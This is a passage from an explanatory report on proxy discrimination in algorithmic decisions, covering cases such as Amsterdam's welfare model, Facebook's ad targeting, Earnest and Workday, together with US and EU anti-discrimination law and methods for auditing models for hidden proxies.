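The demographic parity gap was about 18 percentage points. The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse on it. Dutch applicants fared worse on the measure in the last row because the model was more often wrong when it flagged them. The model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

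Lighthouse's analysis does not trace the bias to particular features, but the training data may explain it. The figures above imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as deserving investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. It also found that its caseworkers wrongly investigated Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

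If caseworkers opened cases against Dutch people and women on weaker grounds, more of those cases would have found no wrongdoing. A model trained on the results would then have learned to treat features common in these groups as signs of low risk. This would explain why the first model erred against non-Dutch applicants and men, the opposite of the caseworkers' bias, though the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

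The city corrected the model by changing the weight of each case in the training data. Among applicants who deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so features that revealed nationality became less useful for predicting the label. The city needed to know each person's nationality to do this, but it did not need a list of proxies.

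The correction worked on the test data, where the share of people wrongly flagged became almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

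In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right cases. The city stopped the pilot that November and went back to caseworkers, whose decisions it knew were also biased. The city's public description of the model, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process.

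The reason for the reversal is unclear. Lighthouse suspects that the cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer wrong flags, but it might not have closed the gaps between groups.

Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be about 17%. A three-point difference between groups that size could plausibly be chance. However, Lighthouse found that the direction of the bias reversed for most of the groups it examined.

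A stricter list would probably not have solved the city's problem. With the same 15 features, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants in its first version and against Dutch applicants in the pilot, so nobody could have predicted from the features alone which group it would disadvantage. The city discovered both biases by comparing the model's mistakes across groups.

A change that Facebook, now Meta, made to its ad targeting provides a more direct test of a proxy list. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by fair-housing groups and agreed to change the tool for housing, credit and job adverts. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored eight profile fields: age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip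 code and "interested in". It otherwise worked like the old tool, so comparing the two comes close to a controlled experiment.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They drew up lists of 10,000 New York voters with known shares of men and women, gave each list to both tools, and showed the same advert to the resulting audiences. Given a list of women, the old tool produced an audience that was 96.1% female, and the new tool produced one that was 91.2% female. For a list of men, the old tool's audience was over 99% male and the new tool's was over 95% male. The new tool also matched the age of the people on a list almost as closely as the old one did.

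Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers had to estimate it. They gave both tools lists of 10,000 Black or white voters from North Carolina. They then estimated how many people from two much larger lists, one of Black voters and one of white voters, were in each new audience.

| Starting list | Tool | Share of the large Black list included | Share of the large white list included |
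|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, the new tool separated the groups slightly more sharply. Starting from Black voters, it was five times as likely to include a Black voter as a white one, compared with about four times for the old tool. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 samples of each race, the new tool was slightly less skewed than the old one. They describe the results on race as only suggestive, because they did not know the race of most people in the audiences.

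A list made up entirely of women is an extreme test, because gender is then one of the best predictors of who belongs on it, and an accurate tool will reconstruct gender from the remaining data. In a more realistic test, the researchers acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They gave Special Ad Audiences a list of Facebook employees and, for comparison, a list of random Americans, then showed the same job advert to the two audiences it produced.

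The audience based on Facebook's employees was 88% male, compared with 54% for the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the employee-based audience and 15% of the random one. An employer who relied on the tool to avoid discrimination would still have advertised mostly to young men.

A longer list might have reduced these skews, but it would have been hard to complete, because Facebook described the tool as matching people on their online behaviour and activity, which can reveal gender or age through many small traces. Even a perfectly balanced audience would not have ensured balanced delivery, because a separate algorithm chose who in the audience saw each advert. When Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted different adverts at one roughly balanced audience, the people who saw adverts for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those who saw adverts for artificial-intelligence jobs were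 66% men.

Sapiezynski and colleagues do not believe that Facebook broke its 2019 agreement. The US government was more critical. In a lawsuit that it filed and settled in June 2022, it alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics, both to find similar users and to choose who saw a housing advert, according to the Justice Department's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

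Meta also stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts. It built a new system to reduce differences in race, ethnicity and sex between the audience an advertiser targets and the people who see the advert. This system starts from measured differences instead of a list of inputs. But it uses the targeted audience as its baseline, so it could not have corrected a skew that Special Ad Audiences had already introduced. An outside reviewer checked the system against agreed targets, and the Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

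### Proxies that a simple list would have caught

Earnest, a US student-loan company, scored applicants for student-loan refinancing partly on their college's cohort default rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with that college. An applicant with a perfect repayment record could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. Almost any reviewer with a proxy list would have questioned this feature.

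In the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state alleges that one feature made Earnest's scorecard penalise Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest dropped the feature in September 2017. The settlement does not include an estimate of the difference. The state also objected to a rule, in force until June 2023, that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, saying it risked discrimination by national origin.

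Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million. The Attorney General announced the settlement on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The terms bar Earnest from using two proxies, the cohort default rate and a college's rank, in any current or future model.

A hand-picked list of proxies suits this kind of model well because people chose the scorecard's features and weights by hand. Removing the default rate would not have changed the other weights unless someone decided to change them. The scorecard might still have disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants through its other features, and the settlement includes no comparison of results before and after September 2017.

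Earnest already had a suitable policy, which required employees to certify in writing to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. According to the state, no employee ever did so, and Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. So nobody seems to have checked the criteria against a list of proxies, which was a bigger problem than any gaps such a list would have had.

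Removing a feature may not remove its influence from later models. The state alleges that Earnest designed the model for its new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. If those decisions included any from before September 2017, the new model could have learned the effect of the default rate from past approvals and rejections, even if the rate was not an input. A review of the new model's inputs would not have detected this.

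Besides banning certain features, the settlement requires Earnest to test its lending models every year and after events such as an update, a new model or a credible employee complaint.

Some Dutch welfare systems used even more obvious proxies. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly on clothing and fluency in Dutch, and it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Anyone listing proxies for a migrant background would put fluency in Dutch near the top. The Fraud Scorecard, an older system used in Amsterdam and Leiden, counted neighbourhood, education and parenthood as risk factors, as well as gender itself.

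Public cases probably understate how often lists of proxy attributes succeed. If a reviewer removes a blatant proxy before launch, journalists and regulators have nothing to investigate. Researchers are also more likely to be interested in cases where a company made a careful list and a bias survived. The known cases can therefore show how lists fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often lists fail.

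### Well-known cases with weaker evidence

Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the most famous example of a model that discriminated through proxies. Dastin (2018) reported on the tool for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, after speaking to five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The team trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

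By 2015, Amazon had realised that the programs were not rating candidates for technical jobs fairly. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral, but Dastin's sources said that the programs could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

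A list of gender proxies drawn up in advance could easily have included "women's" and the names of women's colleges, but it would probably have missed "executed" and "captured", two verbs that the programs favoured and that were more common on male engineers' résumés.

The Amazon case is weaker evidence that models find new proxies when they lose the old ones. Dastin does not establish whether the programs relied more on these verbs after Amazon edited the other terms or had relied on them all along. His sources said the programs could switch to new proxies, not that they had measured this happening. De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiment with biographies is better evidence, because they compared models trained with and without the gendered words.

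Bias may not have been Amazon's only reason for abandoning the programs. Dastin's sources said the programs returned results almost at random, so they would have been of little use even without the bias. The story also contains no figures on how many points a woman's résumé lost or how much Amazon's edits helped.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, and the basic facts of the case are in dispute. Many large employers use Workday's software to process job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him, in some cases within hours.

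Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs allege Workday trained its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. They also argue that the mention of Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics.

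The alleged mechanism resembles Sapiezynski and colleagues' test with Facebook's employees. If a model selects applicants who resemble current staff, any trait common among those staff can count in an applicant's favour, so hiding the name of a college would remove only one clue. It is also hard to tell from a college's name whether a model would favour or penalise the applicant, since some of the language models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Morehouse. Workday's tools are different, so this is not evidence about how they treated Mobley.

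The court has allowed the plaintiffs to argue disparate impact but rejected their claims that Workday intended to discriminate. In June 2026, claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law also survived, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

In September, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age-discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that the lawsuit covers three separate features, which two companies built using different data, and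 that each employer decides whether to switch them on.

Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. But if these applicants joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected or ignored them, their outcomes would look alike whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants in each group at both kinds of employer.

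The plaintiffs' own evidence has a similar problem. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Without applicants' ages, nobody can measure whether the tools gave older people lower scores, however many possible proxies for age the plaintiffs identify. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

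## What the law says about proxies and group data

The Workday plaintiffs can pursue their case without proving intent to discriminate, because US employment law covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The main federal regulation on lending discrimination also covered both until 21 July 2026, but it now covers only disparate treatment, which depends on intent. This change affects which proxies are illegal and how much reason a lender has to look for them.

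### Intent and effect in US law

A lender commits disparate treatment by rejecting applicants for being Black, or by rejecting everyone from a certain postcode to keep Black applicants out. Postcode is neutral on its face, so the second case depends on why the lender used it. Lenders rarely admit to a discriminatory reason, so plaintiffs usually have to infer it from the circumstances, such as a policy's history.

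In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. It held that a policy has a discriminatory purpose only if the government chose it at least partly because it would harm a group, and that knowing about the harm is not enough. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts often use the same idea of intent in other areas of law.

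The legal doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In North Carolina, Duke Power required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not shown that a diploma made anyone better at the work, and the Supreme Court ruled against it without requiring proof that it intended to discriminate.

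These cases usually have three steps. The plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a group, and the defendant then shows a legitimate need for the practice. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the old version of this test for credit. Under that version, a practice that burdened one group more than others could be illegal unless it met a business need that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means.

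The words "as well" are open to dispute. In the earlier example of a bank with two account-age features, the model that used only average account age depended less on the protected attribute than the best model did, but its error was 8% higher. A plaintiff could argue that this is close enough, and the bank could disagree. The bank's defence would be much weaker if its model used only the age of the oldest account, because the average-age model was just as accurate as that one.

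### The 2026 credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other attributes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the Act's main regulation, Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis.

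The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act. US employment law bans certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and housing law bans making homes "otherwise" unavailable. The Supreme Court relied on this wording when it recognised disparate impact under those laws. The credit Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and does not mention effects. According to the Bureau, the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on congressional committee reports.

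The Bureau also worries that disparate impact pushes lenders to consider race when they set policies, which could be unconstitutional, and discourages them from trying new policies. It adds that the extra burden on AI developers could hold back models that would expand access to credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the Act. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. In the first lawsuit against the rule, *NFHA et al v. CFPB* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority.

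The critics' best argument may be the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The Court said this included the Act's section on home loans, even though that section, like the credit Act, has no wording about effects. The Bureau replies that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that the credit Act has no similar exemption. It also notes, fairly, that the Court explained this point only briefly.

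The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit Act allows disparate-impact claims. Since the Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so a judge could reject the Bureau's reading and allow such a claim. Lenders may still have some protection in the meantime, because the Act shields conduct that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

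Two lawsuits ask courts to overturn the rule. Two advocacy groups and two companies that help lenders comply with discrimination law filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will run into January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The rule therefore seems likely to remain in force at least until 2027.

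### Where disparate impact still applies

Other federal agencies have also retreated. On 7 August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact cases, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the agency argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, and that companies can reliably protect themselves only by balancing outcomes by race. It will still pursue intentional discrimination under the credit Act, including cases where a neutral policy hides the intent.

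An agency can stop bringing cases, but it cannot repeal a statute, so the position now varies by type of decision:

| Decision | Main law | Disparate-impact claims in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home loans | Fair Housing Act | Available under the 2015 Supreme Court decision, although the housing department proposed in January to repeal its own regulation on them |
| Other loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Available only if a court rejects the Bureau's reading |
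| Hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Available to private plaintiffs, although the Justice Department issued an opinion in June questioning their constitutionality |
| All of these | State law | Available in many states |

In September, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It says that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable and that federal agencies cannot change state law. National lenders therefore still have good reason to measure gaps between groups. An anonymous commenter told the CFPB that, for this reason, the rule was unlikely to change banks' compliance programmes much.

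State rules can also be stricter than federal law. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes a regulation that New Jersey adopted in December 2025. The association says the rule lets someone challenge a lender's policy using national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap between groups is large or statistically meaningful. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association sued on 3 September, arguing that the rule forces lenders to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the case.

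It matters a great deal who has to prove whether a fairer model exists, because many different models can be nearly equally accurate, which is known as model multiplicity. A lender can't prove that none of them is fairer than its own. At best, it can show that it searched thoroughly. If the plaintiff has to produce the alternative, as in Title VII cases, they usually have to do so without the lender's data or model.

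Colorado's insurance regulator tried to make the question more precise with a numerical test. Its 2023 draft rule would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates after accounting for factors such as age, sex and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would have triggered the regression test of individual features described earlier. Insurers would have looked for proxies only after finding a gap, whereas a developer with a proxy list starts with the features. An insurer with a four-point gap would have passed even if an obvious proxy had caused it.

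### Proxies that nobody chose

A test of intent works best when a person chose the proxy and recorded why. Suppose a lender's reviewers flag a feature as a stand-in for race and find no evidence that it predicts repayment, but a manager keeps it anyway. The reviewers' record would then be useful evidence of intent. If the feature does predict repayment, the case is much weaker. Earnest, for example, could have said that it used colleges' default rates to predict defaults, whatever the effect on Black and Hispanic applicants.

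Suppose a lender trains a model on thousands of features, and the model combines shopping times, phone settings and payment habits into a close stand-in for ethnicity. Nobody designed the combination or knew about it. The disparity could have been enough to start a case under the old test, but under the new one a plaintiff would struggle to show that anyone intended it. Even if the lender later discovered the proxy and kept the model because it was accurate, that would look like acting in spite of the harm, which was not enough to prove intent in *Feeney*.

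Commenters raised this problem with the CFPB, saying that intent is especially hard to prove with AI models. The Bureau answered that neutral policies can still be illegal if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. This answer covers a lender who uses a model to disguise discrimination, but not a model that finds a proxy on its own. The federal credit rule is therefore most useful against the same kind of proxy that a hand-picked list is most likely to catch.

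The new wording could complicate some attempts to make models fairer, because it also covers proxies used to give a group an advantage. In Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation, a model reached parity between men and women by favouring long hair. A lender that deliberately used a neutral feature in this way to approve more women might be using an unlawful proxy. Removing a suspect feature for everyone seems safer, although the lender's reason for removing it could still matter.

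### Using group labels in the United States

Lenders need some information about applicants' groups to find unlisted proxies, but Regulation B generally bars them from asking about race outside home lending, except to test their own compliance. They often estimate race from surname and address instead. Both would rank high on most proxy lists, so a lender may have to keep them out of its model but use them to test it.

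Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep making such estimates to check their compliance. It declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. This leaves lenders without that assurance, though it does not ban the estimates. The FTC calls the usual method "dodgy" and criticises its high error rates among racial minorities.

Correcting a gap carries more legal risk than measuring it. The risk is clearest when each group has a separate cut-off, since two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions because of race or sex. Separate cut-offs did well in Lipton and colleagues' comparison and are among the most effective technical remedies, but they are also among the hardest to defend in court.

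The timing of a fairness adjustment can also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the Court said it needed strong evidence that it would have lost one. The Court also said that while designing a test, employers could consider how to make it fair to all groups.

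By analogy, a lender probably has a stronger legal position if it compares several models before using any of them, chooses one with a smaller gap and applies it to everyone. The group data then affect the choice of model but are not an input for any applicant. This protection is less certain than it used to be. The CFPB and the FTC both object to companies changing policies because of their racial outcomes, and a court that fully accepted this objection might also apply it to the choice of a model.

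### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law recognises two main kinds of discrimination, direct and indirect, and neither requires intent. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its method is appropriate and necessary. It generally cannot justify direct discrimination, so the legality of using a proxy can depend on which kind of discrimination it falls under.

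The EU's Court of Justice has treated the use of some proxies as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and below two metres elsewhere. The Court said this could be direct discrimination if the company's reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. A shopkeeper in the district could complain even though she was not Roma.

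In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, the Court held that country of birth was not enough on its own to establish a person's ethnic origin. A Danish lender had demanded extra proof of identity from a car buyer because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly when it uses a proxy that is inextricably linked to a protected attribute. In their view, inputs that can reveal the attribute (proxy capacity) don't break the law unless the model also uses them as a proxy (proxy use). Their approach can cover a combination of features that the model found by itself, such as age and attendance at a former boys' school. Unlike the US credit rule, it wouldn't require proof that the developer intended to find that combination.

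It is difficult to say how closely a proxy must be linked to a protected trait for its use to count as direct discrimination. In the Adult data, using the value "husband" against an applicant would be a strong candidate. Private household service is less clear, because a few of the people in that occupation are men. A court would probably treat its use as indirect discrimination, which the employer or lender could then try to justify. It would be hard to show that the practice was necessary if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim.

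EU discrimination law also has gaps. Its age rules cover employment but not lending, although national laws may go further. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that discrimination laws usually don't protect people when an AI system disadvantages them based on a new category unrelated to any protected attribute, even if the result is unfair.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about group data than US credit law is. Data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, including ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring, when they strictly need this information to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Providers must also restrict access to the information, not share it with others,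 record why they needed it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Sex and age are not on the list of especially sensitive data, so developers can test for bias by sex or age without this exception, as long as they follow the ordinary data protection rules. The exception covers only providers, so for ethnicity it helps the company that develops a high-risk system more than a bank that buys one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The proposal would also relax the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

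## Auditing the finished model, with or without group labels

A firm that is legally allowed to hold group labels can test its finished model without first guessing which features are proxies. It can start by comparing the model's decisions and mistakes across groups, using people whose data was not used in training. In the earlier example of a bank with 200 loan applicants, the demographic parity gap was 24 percentage points and the equal opportunity gap was 15.

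With only 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points for the first gap and just over 15 for the second. The bank could be fairly confident that its overall approval rates differ between the groups, but chance could explain the gap among people who would repay.

Comparing group averages doesn't show why a gap exists. It can also find no gap when the model uses a proxy, because the proxy's effects can cancel out on average. The remaining tests look for dependence on the group that this comparison can miss.

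### Predicting the group from the model's scores

An auditor can train a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's scores. This would detect the difference between the groups in the earlier example, where both averaged 50 but everyone in group A scored 50 and everyone in group B scored 20 or 80. An auditor can run the same test on a model's internal representation, though this measures only proxy capacity.

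If groups repay at different rates, any accurate score will reveal something about the group, so some predictability is normal. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, suggests comparing how well the score predicts its intended outcome with how well it predicts the group. The test first recalibrates the score for both the outcome and the group, so that a difference in how common they are doesn't distort the comparison. It then assumes that the score predicts the group at least as well as the outcome, and passes the model only if the data clearly contradict this. A model that doesn't pass may be predicting the group, or the auditor may have too little data. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race.

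This test is easy to pass. The bank's loan decisions predict repayment with an average squared error of 0.12 and group membership with an error of 0.24. (Giving everyone a 50% chance would produce 0.25.) The bank would therefore pass despite its parity gap of 24 points. Coston says that the method is not a fairness test, and it seems best suited to catching models that predict the wrong thing altogether. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor chooses. If the outcome is biased past decisions, a model can pass by reproducing the bias, so Coston allows auditors to require a pass on several outcomes, such as grades and later employment.

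### Looking for proxies inside the model

Suppose that half the people in every neighbourhood are keen to borrow. A bank offers loans to the keen people in white neighbourhoods and to the reluctant people in Black ones. Both groups get offers at the same rate, but most of the offers to Black residents go to people who will turn them down. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use a similar example to argue that auditors need to look inside the model. They define proxy use as an intermediate step in the model's calculation that meets two conditions:

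- The result of the step is associated with the group. They measure this with normalised mutual information, from 0 to 1.
- The step influences the decision. They measure this by replacing one person's result with that of another person chosen at random, and counting how often the decision changes.

In the example, the step checks whether a neighbourhood is white. If the neighbourhoods are completely segregated and the groups are equally large, the association is 1 and the influence is 0.5.

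Proxy use requires an association that works in both directions. A postcode can reveal someone's race, but race doesn't reveal a postcode, so a model that uses postcodes counts as using a proxy only if it sorts them along racial lines. A bank that lends in one white suburb and one Black suburb would not count as using a proxy.

Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. Their own definition therefore depends on how the model's calculation is written, so two models that always make the same decisions can get different results.

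Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data without gender, and their method flagged the tree's first question, which was about relationship status. Most people would have put that feature on a proxy list anyway. In a Japanese credit dataset of 125 people, the whole tree had an association with gender of only 0.005, but its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. Datta and colleagues say a lender might justify that question as a business necessity. Their method finds candidate proxies, and people then judge whether each one is acceptable.

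The method needs group labels and full access to the model. It also examines one step at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination.

Yeom and colleagues solve that last problem for linear regression. They let a component contain any share of each term in the model, from none of it to all of it:

$$P = \sum_j \alpha_j w_j x_j, \quad 0 \le \alpha_j \le 1.$$

A component's association is its squared correlation with the group. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. In the earlier example of a bank that learned from biased loan officers, the postcode term has an association of 0.36 and the employment term 0.25. Together they have an association of 0.47, so the combination is a stronger proxy than either term alone.

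There are infinitely many possible components, so the auditor uses an optimisation algorithm to search for the one with the most influence at any chosen level of association. The search took less than a second in Yeom and colleagues' tests, but the exact version sometimes stopped early. A more reliable approximation never misses a proxy, but it overestimated influence by a factor of three or four, so it can raise false alarms.

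One test of the method used a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 features, none of which measures race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of each community's population. The strongest association between any single feature and this attribute was 0.73, but a component built from 58 features reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. A reviewer who checked features individually would have underestimated how strongly the model could represent race.

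Yeom and colleagues also report that the model amplified the association between race and crime rates, from 0.48 for actual rates to 0.65 for predicted rates. Part of that increase may be automatic, because predictions leave out much of the random variation in real crime rates, which makes the same average difference between communities stand out more.

The method found much less proxy use in their copy of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. At an association with race of 0.04, no component had an influence above about 0.04. Much of the remaining proxy use came from gang membership. But the copy explained only about 80% of the variation in the real scores, so the real model could contain proxies that the copy lacks.

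An auditor can't tell from association or influence whom a proxy helps. In the earlier example, an employer used postcode to correct a test that understated one group's merit. Postcode has an association of 0.36 in that model and an influence of 0.10. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, so an auditor following their advice would flag postcode, even though removing it would widen the gap between the groups.

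### Why feature-importance scores can look clean

Feature-importance scores usually come from scrambling one feature at a time, as in Fisher and colleagues' measure of reliance. If race isn't an input, scrambling it changes nothing, however much the model relies on postcode. Even real proxies can look unimportant if several carry the same information, like the artificial cues in Alavi's photographs.

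Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, remove the group's traces from the other features as well. For example, they replace each group's income distribution with a common one, so someone at the 30th percentile of their own group gets the income at the 30th percentile of the common distribution. They then run the model on the altered data, without retraining it, and see how much its predictions change. An outside auditor can do this without seeing how the model works.

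They compared this with an earlier method that only scrambles features, on a decision tree trained on the Adult data. The scores measure how consistent the tree's predictions remained, and 1 means that no predictions changed.

| Feature | Feature scrambled | Feature and its traces removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Race | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Relationship | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Marital status | 0.87 | 0.82 |

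Sex and race had no influence according to the first measure, but removing all traces of sex, as the second measure does, changed 13% of the predictions. Part of that change may come from the method reassigning some values at random, and the figure doesn't show whether women or men lost out.

Adler and colleagues alter one feature at a time, so they can't guarantee that they remove all information about the group. Their method would fail completely on the earlier example, in which renting and having a car loan revealed the group only in combination. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the method would alter nothing, and the group would appear to have no indirect influence on a model that used the combination. The results can also be unreliable when the model is inaccurate. On the German credit data, measuring influence by lost accuracy ranked the features almost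 arbitrarily, although measuring it by changed predictions worked better.

### Estimating race from surname and address

All of these tests need group labels. US lenders without them often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods.

Imagine a city with 80,000 white and 20,000 Black residents. A certain surname belongs to 80 people in each group, so the surname alone gives a 50% chance that someone is Black. A certain neighbourhood is home to 1% of the city's white residents and 6% of its Black residents. BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. It therefore expects 1% of the 80 white people with the surname to live there, or 0.8 people, and 6% of the 80 Black people, or 4.8. For someone with that surname and address, Bayes' rule gives

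$$P(\text{Black}) = \frac{4.8}{4.8 + 0.8} = 86\%.$$

BISG itself relies on two hand-picked proxies, surname and address. Its advantage is that census data show how strongly each is linked to race, but a lender's applicants may differ from the census population.
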